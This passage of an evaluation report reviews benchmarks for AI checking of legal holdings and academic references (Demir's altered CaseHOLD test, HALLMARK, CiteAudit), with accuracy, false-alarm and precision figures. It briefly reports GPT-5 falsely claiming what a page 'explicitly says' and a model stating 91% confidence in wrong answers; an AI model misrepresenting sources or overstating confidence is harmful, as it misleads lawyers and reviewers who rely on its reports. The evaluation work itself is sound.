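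Demir made that strategy unreliable. In 1,670 of the 5,314 test questions, he replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case. He also gave every question a sixth option, that none of the listed holdings was right. In one altered question, the passage says that a court should not introduce a remedy that looks better for the appellant in hindsight, and cites In re Bernal. The replacement holding concerns a failure to pursue remedies in time. All six generative models (ordinary language models that write text) chose it, although the court had not cited Bernal for that holding.

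The models did not receive the text of the cited decisions, so they had to choose the holding that fit the passage using only the passage and whatever they had retained about the case. Demir used 406 of the original questions to test how much they relied on that retained knowledge. Given only the citation, Gemini 3.8 Flash still picked the right holding 74% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But replacing the names and citations in the full passage with fictitious ones lowered the ten models' accuracy by at most 5.7 points. The models had evidently learned a good deal of case law but did not need it for most questions.

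### What a decision model is

Four of Demir's ten models were decision models, a type that became popular in September 2026. Rafe and Das (2026) define them in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* as models that return a probability for each declared option in a single pass, without generating text. For a CaseHOLD question, the output might be 60% for one holding, 25% for "none of these" and small probabilities for the rest.

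The company TypeSafe released the first of these models, Jev, and calls the type "System One", after Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking. TypeSafe's founder, Diogo Almeida, writes in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (2026) that Jev "can't" hallucinate. This is true in the sense that Jev can only choose among the options it receives, so it cannot invent a case, but it can still choose the wrong option.

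Such a model is useful as a checker if its probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that answers with a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026) tested Jev on 37 datasets and found its choice probabilities well calibrated. Asking a generative model to state its confidence may not work as well. In a pilot by Demir, GPT-6 Luna reported an average confidence of 91% in the holdings it chose when none of the options was right.

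A decision model gives no reasons (Willison, 2026, *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*), so a lawyer can't see why it rejected a holding. But GPT-5 made false claims about what a page "explicitly says", which suggests that written reasons don't always help.

### How often the models abstained

These are the results of Demir's test, run in October 2026. The percentages in the third column are for the original five-option questions.

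| Model | Type | Correct, original test | Chose a holding when none was right | Abstained when one was right | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | Decision | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% | $0.035 |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% | $0.021 |
| pplx-decider 1.2 | Decision | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% | $0.012 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 72.2% | 60.8% | 9.5% | $0.058 |
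| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% | $0.659 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 74.6% | 61.6% | 7.0% | $0.065 |
| Mistral Small | Generative | 70.9% | 65.1% | 7.7% | $0.234 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% | $0.077 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% | $0.066 |
| GPT-4o mini | Generative | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% | $0.084 |

When no option was right, the generative models still chose a holding 38–86% of the time. Jev did so least often, at 30%, but it also abstained on more than a quarter of the questions that had a right answer.

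Jev was more cautious than pplx-decider but worse at recognizing a missing holding. Demir compared the models across all abstention thresholds, using the area under the curve, and pplx-decider scored 0.887 to Jev's 0.784. Any decision model can be made more cautious by lowering the probability of "none of these" at which it abstains, so a user who wanted more abstentions would probably do better to lower pplx-decider's threshold than to switch to Jev. Gemini 3.8 Flash did slightly better than either at its own level of caution. It recognized 62% of the questions without a right answer, whereas pplx-decider, set to abstain wrongly just as often, recognized 58%.

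Most of the generative models were small and inexpensive, and for those that can reason, Demir used the lowest reasoning setting above none. The results therefore don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do with more time to reason. Demir also didn't report how a lawyer would do once "none of these" became an option. The law student's 94% is for the original questions, and some replacement holdings may fit their passages well enough to mislead a person too.

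### Accepting an answer only when two models agree

Demir also combined the two types of model in what he calls an agreement gate. The system accepts a generative model's answer only if a decision model independently chooses the same option, and sends every other question to a person. He measured the effect on 3,720 questions:

| Outcome | Gemini 3.8 Flash alone | Gemini with pplx-decider |
|---|---|---|
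| Correct | 78.5% | 78.0% |
| Wrong citation | 18.4% | 9.4% |
| Unnecessary review | 3.0% | 12.7% |

The gate removed about 335 wrong citations and added about 360 unnecessary human reviews of questions that had a right answer. Running pplx-decider as well costs about one cent per thousand questions.

To weigh the two outcomes, Demir multiplies a system's wrong citations by k, the cost of a wrong citation relative to an unnecessary review, and adds the unnecessary reviews:

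Total cost = k × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews

At k = 1, the totals are nearly equal, at 21.4 for Gemini alone and 22.1 for the gate. At k = 5, the total is 95.0 for Gemini alone and 59.7 for the gate. The gate is better when k exceeds about 1.1. At k = 10, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of the questions to a person and left wrong citations at about 2% or less.

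The 12.7% understates the reviewer's workload because it leaves out questions that had no right answer and that the system correctly referred to a person. About 31% of the test questions had no right answer. At most 9.4% of all questions ended in a wrong citation, so the gate must have flagged at least another 22%. In total, a person would see at least a third of the questions, compared with a little under a quarter for Gemini alone.

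In practice, the right authority may be missing less often than in this test. The total workload would then fall, but a larger share of the reviews would be unnecessary. The gate sent about 19% of the answerable questions to review, while Gemini alone sent about 4%.

The gate works because different models tend to make different mistakes. In the New York test by Demir and Canbaz, at least three of the seven models failed on 290 claims, but all seven failed on only eight. The gate can't catch a mistake that both of its models make, and all the wrong citations that remained were mistakes of this kind.

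### How closely the tests resemble real filings

Citing the wrong page of the right case is usually less serious than the misrepresentations judges complain about. A reader of the altered Trump Casino citation would find the quotation seven pages earlier, and the case would still support the argument. In Jakes v. Youngblood, by contrast, the cited decision did not discuss the rule at all. We therefore can't use the 37–61% recall on wrong pages to estimate how many misrepresented holdings a model would miss. Page errors can still matter in court. Liu and colleagues mention a federal court in Ohio that warned a lawyer it would disregard case citations without pinpoint pages.

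Verma's diagnosis may apply more widely than the scores do, because real misquotations often fit the topic. Liu and colleagues describe a filing in Harris v. Take-Two Interactive that quoted the Supreme Court's decision in Chambers v. NASCO on the power of courts "to police themselves and to sanction bad-faith litigation conduct". The quoted sentence is not in Chambers, but a checker that only compared topics would accept the citation because the decision concerns a court's power to punish bad faith.

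The swaps to a different case may be easier to detect than a real error. In the published examples, Verma changes only the reporter citation, which does not include the case name. If the original name stayed in the paragraph, a model could sometimes notice that the supplied text came from another case, without judging whether it supported the claim.

Verma also tried a more realistic substitution on small samples of 33 to 37 citations, replacing a case with one that the original decision distinguishes (explains why it does not apply) or criticizes. With the original prompt, the models caught 68–100% of these substitutions, and each model did better on them than on wrong pages in opinions. Verma suggests that such errors may be even harder to detect than wrong pages, but these results suggest the opposite, at least for opinions.

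Demir's removed holdings cover only one way that authority can be missing. A lawyer may also find a case that a later court has overruled, or one from a jurisdiction whose law does not apply. The test also presents five candidate holdings, while a person checking a finished brief sees one claim and one citation, so the test is closer to choosing an authority while writing than to checking one afterwards.

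Neither study includes partial support, where a source supports a narrower claim than the one in the text. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the example of someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. An answer could say yes and cite Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A), a real provision that sets a 30-day deadline for appeals. But the next paragraph of the rule gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A checker given only the cited paragraph would find "30 days" there. To catch the error, it would have to identify the parties and look up a provision that the answer didn't cite.

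## HALLMARK: why more lookups can mean more false alarms

In *HALLMARK*, a benchmark published in July and revised in the autumn, agents with access to large, free indexes of research papers wrongly flagged over 40% of the good references in the main test (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026). This happened even though references to papers ought to be easier to check than legal citations. A checker usually has to find out only whether the title, authors, venue and year belong to a real paper, and anyone can search several of these indexes.

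### The entries and their errors

HALLMARK contains 2,526 references in BibTeX, a plain-text format with a labeled field for each part of a reference. The 1,036 good ones come mostly from DBLP, an index of computer science, and describe papers from five machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. Kim and colleagues made most of the 1,490 bad ones by altering real references. Language models invented some of the rest, and 108 come from documented incidents.

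The bad entries cover 14 types of error in three tiers, which reflect how much work a person would need to find the error.

| Tier | Types of error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (one check) | DOI that leads nowhere, invented venue, placeholder authors, future date | The authors are "John Doe and Jane Smith" |
| Medium (comparing several fields) | Invented title with real authors, wrong venue, wrong authors, preprint cited as a conference paper, real DOI with invented details, details merged from several papers, missing authors | A paper from the NeurIPS conference appears under ICML, another conference |
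| Hard (closer comparison or several sources) | Title wrong by a word or two, wholly invented paper, preprint with the wrong venue and year | "Attention Is All You Want" instead of "Attention Is All You Need" |

Each entry also has expected results for six sub-tests: whether the DOI works, the title exists, the authors match, the venue is right, the necessary fields are present, and the databases agree with the entry. The altered "Attention" reference fails only the title and agreement tests, so a checker that only followed the DOI would accept it. About three of the six sub-tests help distinguish one type of error from another. Every bad entry fails the agreement test, so failing it doesn't show what is wrong.

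HALLMARK's mix of errors is more even than the mix found in practice. Of 72 real hallucinated references that the researchers sorted into these types, 40 were wholly invented papers. In the main test set, wholly invented papers make up only about one in eight of the bad entries, and small errors in references to real papers are much more common.

### Direct prompting against five lookups

The main test set has 606 bad entries and 513 good ones. In the direct test, a model received one entry and a list of the 14 error types with short definitions, and had to label the entry valid, hallucinated or uncertain.

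An agent could make up to five lookups before its verdict. One agent searched Crossref, where publishers register DOIs, along with OpenAlex, a free index of research, and arXiv. Two others had a single tool, bibtex-updater, a program by Reizinger that searches several databases itself and reports how well the reference matches. These are the results from May 2026, in percent:

| Model | Agent's tool | Recall, direct | Recall, agent | False-positive rate, direct | False-positive rate, agent |
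|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Three databases | 83.7 | 96.7 | 41.1 | 47.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | bibtex-updater | 83.7 | 98.0 | 41.1 | 47.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | bibtex-updater | 78.1 | 99.0 | 12.7 | 43.1 |

With the three databases, GPT-5.1 found about 79 more bad entries than it did from memory, but the number of good references it wrongly flagged also rose, from 211 to about 245. This number rose even though lookups should clear many real papers that a model does not remember. GPT-5.1's F1 score still increased from 76.6% to 81.6%, because more than half of the entries in this test set are bad.

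Sonnet 4.6's false-positive rate rose much more, by a factor of about 3.4. Without tools, Sonnet had raised far fewer false alarms than GPT-5.1, but with bibtex-updater the two models' rates were only four points apart. Kim and colleagues conclude that the extra false alarms come from the harness, not the model.

Results on a second test set of 831 entries only partly support this conclusion. GPT-5.1's false-positive rate rose again with the three databases, from 48.1% to 55.8%, but with bibtex-updater it fell to 35.6%.

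### When one database has no record

Kim and colleagues attribute the false alarms to agents' tendency to flag a reference as soon as one database returns no match, even though each database lacks many real papers. Searching more databases then makes a false alarm more likely, because a real paper is more likely to be missing from at least one of them.

The researchers tested this rule without a language model. They searched Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv for every title in the main test set and counted a database as confirming the reference if it returned a sufficiently similar title. They then applied three rules to the same search results:

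| Flag the reference if | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any database lacks it | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| At least two of the three lack it | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| All three lack it | 25.1% | 4.9% |

These rates imply that only 27% of the real papers turned up in all three databases. Another 53% turned up in two, 15% in one and 5% in none. Flagging a paper only when all three databases miss it, rather than when any one does, reduces false alarms about 15-fold with the same searches.

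The stricter rule misses three-quarters of the bad entries because it checks only titles. A reference with the right title and the wrong authors passes, since the databases contain a paper with that title. To catch such errors, a checker also has to compare the other fields with the record it finds. bibtex-updater does both and, on its own, reaches 82.0% recall with a 5.1% false-positive rate.

The simulation shows how many good references the "any" rule would wrongly flag, but not how often an agent followed that rule. GPT-5.1's agent wrongly flagged 47.8% of good references, well below the simulated 72.9%, so it must often have accepted a paper despite finding it missing from a database, or stopped searching before it reached a database that lacked the paper.

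The explanation is also somewhat different for the agents that used bibtex-updater, which already combines results from several databases. The program was inconclusive about 147 entries in the main test set. The agents' instructions listed "not_found" among the results that suggest a hallucinated reference, and they allowed only two verdicts, valid and hallucinated, while the direct prompt also allowed "uncertain". An agent with an inconclusive report therefore had to pick one of the two, and the instructions made "hallucinated" the more likely choice. This is still a fault in the harness, but changing a few lines might partly correct it.

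A search can also fail for technical reasons. Semantic Scholar, another index, rejected the researchers' access key during part of the work, and OpenAlex began to require a key in early 2026. In one comparison, 53.7% of entries had at least one lookup that never finished. With working keys and slower requests, the share fell to 10.0%. If a harness reports such a failure as "no record found", an agent may mistake it for evidence of fabrication.

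### References that the databases cover well

GPT-5.1 raised few false alarms with bibtex-updater on another set of references. Walters and Wilder had asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews on 42 topics across the humanities and sciences, then checked the citations by hand. Kim and colleagues converted 341 of the citations to journal articles for use with HALLMARK. Working from memory, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 28.5% of the good citations. With bibtex-updater, it wrongly flagged only 4.5%, and its recall rose from 84.6% to 97.5%.

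This test used the same model and tool as the main test, but its good references were to journal articles that the databases cover well, so the tool could usually confirm them. The agent seldom had to interpret an inconclusive report. An agent's false-positive rate on one literature is therefore a poor predictor of its rate on another.

Even within machine learning, the risk of a false alarm varies by conference. Averaged over 18 checkers, the false-positive rate was 44% for good references to ICML papers, 36% for ICLR and 32% for NeurIPS, but 13% for AAAI and 9% for CVPR. None of the good ICML, ICLR or NeurIPS references in the public test sets has a DOI, while every AAAI and CVPR reference has one. Models without search tools show a similar pattern, so a missing DOI probably makes a reference look suspicious even without a failed lookup.

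### Four ways to use the same checker

Kim and colleagues combined GPT-5.1 with bibtex-updater in three ways, and the results are the strongest evidence that the harness matters. The first row shows the results for bibtex-updater alone.

| Arrangement | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| bibtex-updater alone | 82.0% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.1 decides whether to run it and how to interpret the result | 98.0% | 47.0% |
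| The harness always runs it and puts the report in GPT-5.1's prompt | 84.3% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5.1 sees only the entries that the program cannot decide | 97.4% | 3.9% |

When the report was always in the prompt, GPT-5.1 often disregarded it. The program alone caught 98.5% of references with the wrong authors, but GPT-5.1 caught only 47.8% with the report in its prompt, hardly more than the 44.8% it caught from memory. The model apparently treated a mismatch in the report as a possible database error.

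The arrangement in the last row is a cascade, in which a cheap checker handles the clear cases and a more expensive one handles the rest. It works in these steps:

1. The program looks for obvious faults, such as a DOI that leads nowhere or a year in the future.
2. It searches Crossref, DBLP and Semantic Scholar by title and first author, and looks up any arXiv identifier.
3. It scores the records it finds, giving 70% of the weight to the similarity of the titles and 30% to the overlap between the authors, and keeps the best match.
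4. It compares the DOI, title, authors, year and venue with that record, then marks the entry as verified, hallucinated or uncertain.
5. A language model with up to five tool calls examines only the uncertain entries.
6. The harness either leaves any remaining uncertain entries undecided or flags them.

On the main test set, the program verified 498 entries, flagged 384 and passed 237 to Sonnet 4.6, which flagged 151, cleared two and left 84 undecided. With the undecided entries also flagged, the cascade had 99.0% recall and a 3.7% false-positive rate.

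These counts suggest that the model contributed very little. The cascade flagged 619 entries, about 600 of them correctly. If the harness had flagged all 237 uncertain entries without using Sonnet, it would have flagged only two more, with recall still at about 99% and a false-positive rate of about 4%. GPT-5.1 cleared 11 entries, nearly all of them bad, which slightly lowered recall.

The language model was much more useful on biomedical references. Kim and colleagues assembled 152 valid references from 2021 to 2023, and bibtex-updater left 71% of them (about 108) undecided. Flagging every undecided entry would have given a false-positive rate of about 82%. Sonnet cleared most of those entries, and the full cascade had a false-positive rate of 18.9%, with 97.5% recall.

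### Why the cascade's scores are an upper bound

Reizinger developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark. The benchmark's 14 error types and six sub-tests partly mirror the program's stages, so the program may catch these errors more easily than errors someone else chose. Kim and colleagues therefore leave the program and the cascades out of their ranking and describe the scores as an upper bound.

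The choice of good references probably matters even more. The researchers kept a paper only if its title appeared in at least two databases and its authors and venue were consistent. That is sensible for an answer key, but it excludes the real papers that a database checker would find hardest to confirm. It also explains why "uncertain" was a reliable sign of a bad entry. At least 216 of the 237 entries that reached the model were bad, whereas over half of the uncertain biomedical entries were good.

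Some evidence suggests that the program does more than reproduce the benchmark's labels. An audit found 52 real papers that the researchers had wrongly labeled as hallucinated, and the program had already accepted 40 of them. The program also caught 92.9% of the errors in ChatGPT's citations, which nobody had designed around it, with a false-positive rate of 7.6%. But it caught only a quarter of the ChatGPT references with wrong authors, compared with 98.5% in the main test, although the ChatGPT set had only 12 of them.

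### Precision when few references are bad

More than half of the entries in HALLMARK's main test set are bad. Kim and colleagues use 2% as a realistic figure for references submitted to a conference. To see how this difference changes precision, let b be the base rate of bad entries, R the recall and F the false-positive rate.

A randomly chosen reference is both bad and flagged with probability b × R. It is both good and flagged with probability (1 − b) × F. The two together make up all the flags. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged reference is bad, which is the precision, by dividing the share of correct flags by the share of all flags:

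Precision = b × R / (b × R + (1 − b) × F)

If 2% of 1,000 references are bad, the GPT-5.1 agent with three databases would catch about 19 of the 20 bad ones (20 × 0.967) and wrongly flag about 468 of the 980 good ones (980 × 0.478). Its precision would be 19 in 487, or about 4%. The table applies the same calculation to other checkers, using their scores on the main test set.

| Checker | Bad references caught | Good references wrongly flagged | Precision |
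|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, direct | 17 | 403 | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 agent, three databases | 19 | 468 | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct (May) | 16 | 124 | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent, bibtex-updater | 20 | 422 | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, direct | 10 | 49 | 16% |
| bibtex-updater alone | 16 | 50 | 25% |
| Cascade with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20 | 36 | 35% |

Sonnet's agent would catch four more bad references than Sonnet alone, but someone would have to review about 300 more good ones. GPT-5.1's precision is the same with and without the databases, although both its recall and its false-positive rate rose. The formula is easier to interpret here in terms of odds:

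Odds that a flag is correct = b / (1 − b) × R / F

At a 2% base rate, the odds that a reference is fabricated are 1 to 49 before any check. For half of all flags to be correct, recall would have to be 49 times the false-positive rate. Even with perfect recall, that means wrongly flagging no more than about 2% of good references. GPT-5.1's ratio of recall to false-positive rate is about 2 both with and without lookups, because lookups raised recall and false alarms by nearly the same proportion. The cascade's ratio is about 27.

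A 2% base rate may be too high for outright fabrications. At the 0.39% that Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv in 2025, the cascade's precision would be about 9% and the GPT-5.1 agent's under 1%. The rate Kim and colleagues measured on real submissions was indistinguishable from zero. But HALLMARK also includes errors that human authors make, such as a wrong venue, so the base rate for everything it covers is probably higher than for fabrications alone.

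False alarms also add up within a paper. If the cascade wrongly flags 3.7% of good references, a paper with 50 good references will get nearly two false alarms on average. If these errors were independent, about 85% of such papers would get at least one. Kim and colleagues therefore advise against automatic rejection, and conferences that have screened submissions had people confirm the flags.

An author checking one bibliography may still prefer the GPT-5.1 agent, which misses almost no fabricated citations. But a conference with 10,000 submissions might have half a million references to check, and the agent would wrongly flag over 200,000 of them.

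### Papers newer than the training data

A model without search tools can't recognize a paper published after its training data ends. Many models label these papers fabricated instead of answering "uncertain". Kim and colleagues measured this with 300 real papers from 2024 and 2025. The table shows the percentage of valid references that models wrongly flagged without searching.

| Model | Papers from 2021–2023 | Papers from 2024–2025 |
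|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 59.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14.6 | 76.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41.1 | 75.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.8 | 41.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7 | 12.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.2 | 7.3 |

GPT-5.1, whose training data ends in September 2024, flagged 99.3% of the real papers from 2025. GPT-5.4, whose training data ends in August 2025, flagged 56.8%. More recent training data evidently helps, but GPT-5.4 also flagged 28.0% of the real papers from 2024, which its training data should have covered.

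The two Claude models did not get worse. They may have seen the newer papers in training, or they may be less inclined to reject what they do not recognize. To separate these explanations, Kim and colleagues gave each model the titles of 150 real papers from 2024 and 2025 and asked who wrote them. Opus 4.7 answered correctly for only 29%, yet it accepted 84% of the rest. This suggests that it is less inclined to reject unfamiliar papers, although a model may recognize a title without being able to list the authors.

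Every model's training data ends at some date, and the newest references in a manuscript are the most likely to be missing from it. The models tested here are all at least several months old, and newer ones will recognize later papers, but they will have cutoffs too. In a test on 35 real preprints from February 2026, 15 of 18 checkers flagged all of them. In another test, on biomedical papers from 2026, the date was among the reasons given for 89% of the models' false alarms, for example that 2026 was in the future. Putting today's date in the prompt could prevent that particular mistake.

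The researchers instead tried reminding models that their knowledge has a cutoff and telling them to answer "uncertain" if they could not recall a paper. GPT-5.1 then wrongly flagged none of the newer papers it judged, but it answered "uncertain" for 94% of all the newer references and 53% of the older ones. Sonnet 4.6 was more selective, answering "uncertain" for 49% of the newer references and 9% of the older ones. Lookups don't fully solve the problem either, because Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar can take weeks or months to add a new preprint.

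### Prompt wording and changes between runs

The percentages also depend heavily on the prompt. Kim and colleagues tried four versions on 150 entries. With the standard prompt, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 58.0% of the good references. Removing the list of 14 error types lowered this to 42.0%. A much shorter prompt lowered it to 21.2%, but also lowered recall from 91.4% to 72.0%. Listing many possible errors may make a model more likely to find fault with a reference.

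The order of the models hardly changed from one prompt to another, so the rankings are more reliable than the rates. The prompts also affect the comparison between direct prompting and agents, because the agents' instructions left out both the list of error types and the "uncertain" option. GPT-5.1's false-positive rate rose seven points with the three databases, but rewording its prompt had a larger effect, so the rise is weak evidence about lookups. Sonnet's rate rose 30 points, which is stronger evidence because no rewording changed it by more than about 11 points.

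Results also changed when the prompt stayed the same. The researchers ran Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on the main test set in May and again in September, with the same model names, prompt and settings:

| Model | Recall, May | Recall, September | False-positive rate, May | False-positive rate, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.1% | 91.6% | 12.7% | 16.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.2% | 90.6% | 7.2% | 15.4% |

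Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to changes in the online service behind the model names. Opus had the higher F1 score in May and Sonnet in September, by 0.3 points each time, so neither is clearly better. The 3.4-fold rise for Sonnet's agent is calculated from two May results. The rise would be 2.7-fold if measured against Sonnet's direct result from September, but part of that difference would come from the change in the service.

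### What counts as a hallucinated citation

Some of HALLMARK's bad entries refer to papers that a reader could easily find. Kim and colleagues single out four types: a wrong venue, a preprint cited as a conference paper, a shortened author list, and a preprint with the wrong venue and year. The four make up about a quarter of the bad entries.

HALLMARK rescored 20 checkers on the set of 831 entries under different definitions and compared them by the Matthews correlation coefficient. This measure combines correct and incorrect verdicts on both good and bad entries. It is 1 for a perfect checker and about 0 for guessing.

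| Treatment of the four types | Cascade with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | bibtex-updater alone |
|---|---|---|
| Count as hallucinated | 0.941 | 0.738 |
| Left out of the test | 0.936 | 0.845 |
| Count as good, so that a flag is a false alarm | 0.668 | 0.688 |

The cascade flagged 99.3% of these entries, and bibtex-updater flagged 59.7%. The cascade therefore gains more than bibtex-updater when these flags count as correct, but falls behind that simpler program when they count as false accusations.

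Conferences define a hallucinated reference differently. According to Kim and colleagues, ICML counts a reference as hallucinated only if no document with a similar title can be found, so a wrong venue or a swapped author list does not count. ICLR (2026) counted references with egregiously wrong details as well as references to documents that did not exist. ACL, a language technology conference, referred to "non-existent literature" when it rejected papers this year, but its policy does not define a hallucinated reference.

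ICML's definition would exclude more than the four types. Kim and colleagues say the other ten types cover works that do not exist, but they made many of those entries by changing one field of a real reference, such as the DOI, the year or a word in the title. Only three types clearly have titles that belong to no real paper: invented titles with real authors, real DOIs with invented details, and wholly invented papers. The main test set has about 150 such entries among its 606 bad ones. The rule that flagged a reference only if all three databases lacked it caught about 152 bad entries. If these are mostly the same entries, the rule's recall would be close to 100% under ICML's definition instead of 25%.

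The choice has serious consequences for authors. The statistics blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (Jessica, 2026) describes a debate over whether one hallucinated reference should lead to a paper's retraction or only a correction. A wrong venue is much weaker evidence of careless AI use than a paper that doesn't exist, and a single yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish the two.

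Other benchmarks use a middle category. *CiteCheck* (2026) labels physics references as exact, minor or major, according to how faithfully they describe a real work. *Detecting Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Model Outputs (Student Abstract)* uses the labels valid, partially valid and hallucinated. With labels like these, a conference could investigate a citation to an invented paper but only ask for a correction when a citation lists a NeurIPS paper under ICML.

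## CiteAudit: dividing the check among several agents

In HALLMARK's most accurate arrangement, a program settled the clear cases and one language model examined the rest. CiteAudit, a checker from the University of Notre Dame and Lehigh University, also follows a fixed order of steps but divides the steps among several agents. The team published it in February 2026 and later revised the results. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* described the first version under the heading "Five specialized agents beat a single model". The heading overstates the evidence, because CiteAudit also differs from its competitors in its language model and search method.

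### The four stages

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, describe a controller that passes each reference through up to four stages:

1. An extractor agent reads the PDF and copies the title, authors, web address and venue of each reference into separate fields.
2. A memory agent compares the reference with those the system has already verified. If the similarity is above 0.92, the system accepts the reference and stops.
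3. A web agent searches Google and downloads the full text of the top five results. A judge agent compares the reference with them. If it matches, the system accepts it and adds it to the memory.
4. If it doesn't match, a scholar agent fetches a record from an authoritative source such as Google Scholar, and the judge compares again. After a second failure, the system labels the reference hallucinated.

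The controller, the extractor and the judge all run on Qwen3-VL-235B, an Alibaba model that can read images as well as text. CiteAudit's agents are therefore largely one model with different instructions, plus a store of earlier results, a search engine and a program that retrieves scholarly records.

Shi and colleagues write the judge's rule as a product:

Match = T × A × U × V

T, A, U and V stand for the title, authors, web address and venue. Each is 1 if the field exactly matches the evidence and 0 otherwise, so a single wrong field makes the product 0.

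The order of the stages should limit false alarms, because the system flags a reference only if both searches fail to match it. HALLMARK's agents, by contrast, often flagged a reference after one empty result. The order also saves time, since the slow scholarly search runs only on references that the web search could not confirm.

The memory stage is riskier. It uses cosine similarity, which compares two texts as lists of numbers and gives 1 when the lists point in the same direction. If the correct version of a reference is already in the memory, a version with one altered word might score above 0.92, and the system would accept it before the judge saw it.

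### Tracing a reference with the wrong authors

The reference list of *RefLens* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), a paper that presents another citation checker, contains a real example. It cites *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews* (Chelli, Descamps and colleagues, 2024) with the correct title, journal, volume and article number, but lists five authors: Chelli, Descamps, Lavoué, Wintenberger and Morel. The paper has ten authors, including the first three but not Wintenberger or Morel. It is impossible to tell from the reference whether a person or a language model added those two names.

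In CiteAudit, the extractor would copy the five names into the author field. If the memory held nothing similar, the web agent would search for the title and should find the paper, which is free to read online. The judge would find that the title and journal agree but the authors do not, so A would be 0 and the match would fail. The scholar agent would then fetch the paper's official record, which has the same ten authors. The match would fail again, and the system would flag the reference and report an author mismatch.

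The formula gives that result, but the judge follows written instructions, which are looser. In the revised paper, the instructions require the title to match but are lenient about the authors. Three of the five names are right, so the judge might accept the reference. An earlier version of the instructions required every listed author to appear in the source, and Wintenberger and Morel do not.

Neither version gives the judge a DOI or other identifier, although Shi and colleagues count a citation with a false identifier as hallucinated. A citation that gives a real paper an invented DOI should therefore pass unless another part of the system checks the DOI. This is hard to reconcile with the high recall they report on a test set that includes such citations.

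### Two test sets

For the first test set, the researchers made 2,500 bad references by altering real ones. They gave 1,000 a wrong title, 1,000 wrong authors, and 500 a wrong venue, year or identifier. They kept an altered reference only if they could find no matching scholarly record. The set also contains 3,586 real references.

The second set has 467 bad references that occurred naturally in papers, along with 2,889 real ones. Bad references make up 41% of the altered set and 14% of the natural set. The table shows recall and false-positive rates (FPR) in percent. All the false-positive rates except CiteAudit's follow from the published counts.

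| Checker | Recall, altered set | FPR, altered set | Recall, natural set | FPR, natural set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit, revised | 97.1 | 3.8 | 95.1 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4 | 0.0 | 78.4 | 47.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0 | 93.8 | 74.7 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2 | 14.2 | 75.2 | 14.3 |
| GPTZero | 72.4 | about 18 | 72.4 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 50.6 | 38.2 | 49.8 | 38.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 67.0 | 26.2 | 20.3 | 26.2 |
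| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.5 | 10.6 | 17.8 | 10.6 |

GPTZero is a commercial service best known for detecting AI-written text, and it also checks references. The other baselines are language models from 2025 or earlier.

In its revised version, CiteAudit missed about 72 of the altered references and 23 of the natural ones. The Decoder, covering the first version, reported that the system caught every bad reference in both sets, with 167 false alarms in the altered set (4.7%) and 100 in the natural set (3.5%). The revised false-positive rate is lower on the altered set but higher on the natural set, with about 150 false alarms on the latter. At the 2% base rate used for HALLMARK, the revised rates for the natural set would give a precision of about 27%.

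The first version also listed CiteAudit's price as zero, because the researchers ran the model themselves instead of paying a provider for each token. That price leaves out the considerable cost of the Nvidia B200 chips they used.

### Two sets that disagree about the baselines

On the altered set, GPT-5.2 did about as well as CiteAudit, with an F1 score of 95.5% compared with the roughly 96% implied by CiteAudit's revised rates. GPT-5.2 missed 216 bad references but wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 real ones, so an editor who wanted to avoid false accusations would have preferred it. CiteAudit did much better than GPT-5.2 only on the natural set, where GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged 1,379 of the 2,889 real references.

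Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed in the opposite direction. It wrongly flagged 3,364 of the 3,586 real references in the altered set, but only 756 of the 2,889 in the natural set.

Natural references come from manuscripts and often have incomplete or untidy details, which could make a checker more likely to flag them. That might explain the results for GPT-5.2 and GPTZero, but it can't explain why Sonnet became much less likely to flag references. Something besides the difficulty of the references probably changed between the tests, such as how often the models searched or how the researchers' software parsed the models' answers.

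Shi and colleagues nevertheless call the two sets statistically consistent, based on a test of GPTZero's recall, which was 72.4% on both. Recall depends only on the bad references, so the test can't show whether the real references in the two sets are similar. GPTZero's false-positive rate rose from about 18% on one set to 47% on the other.

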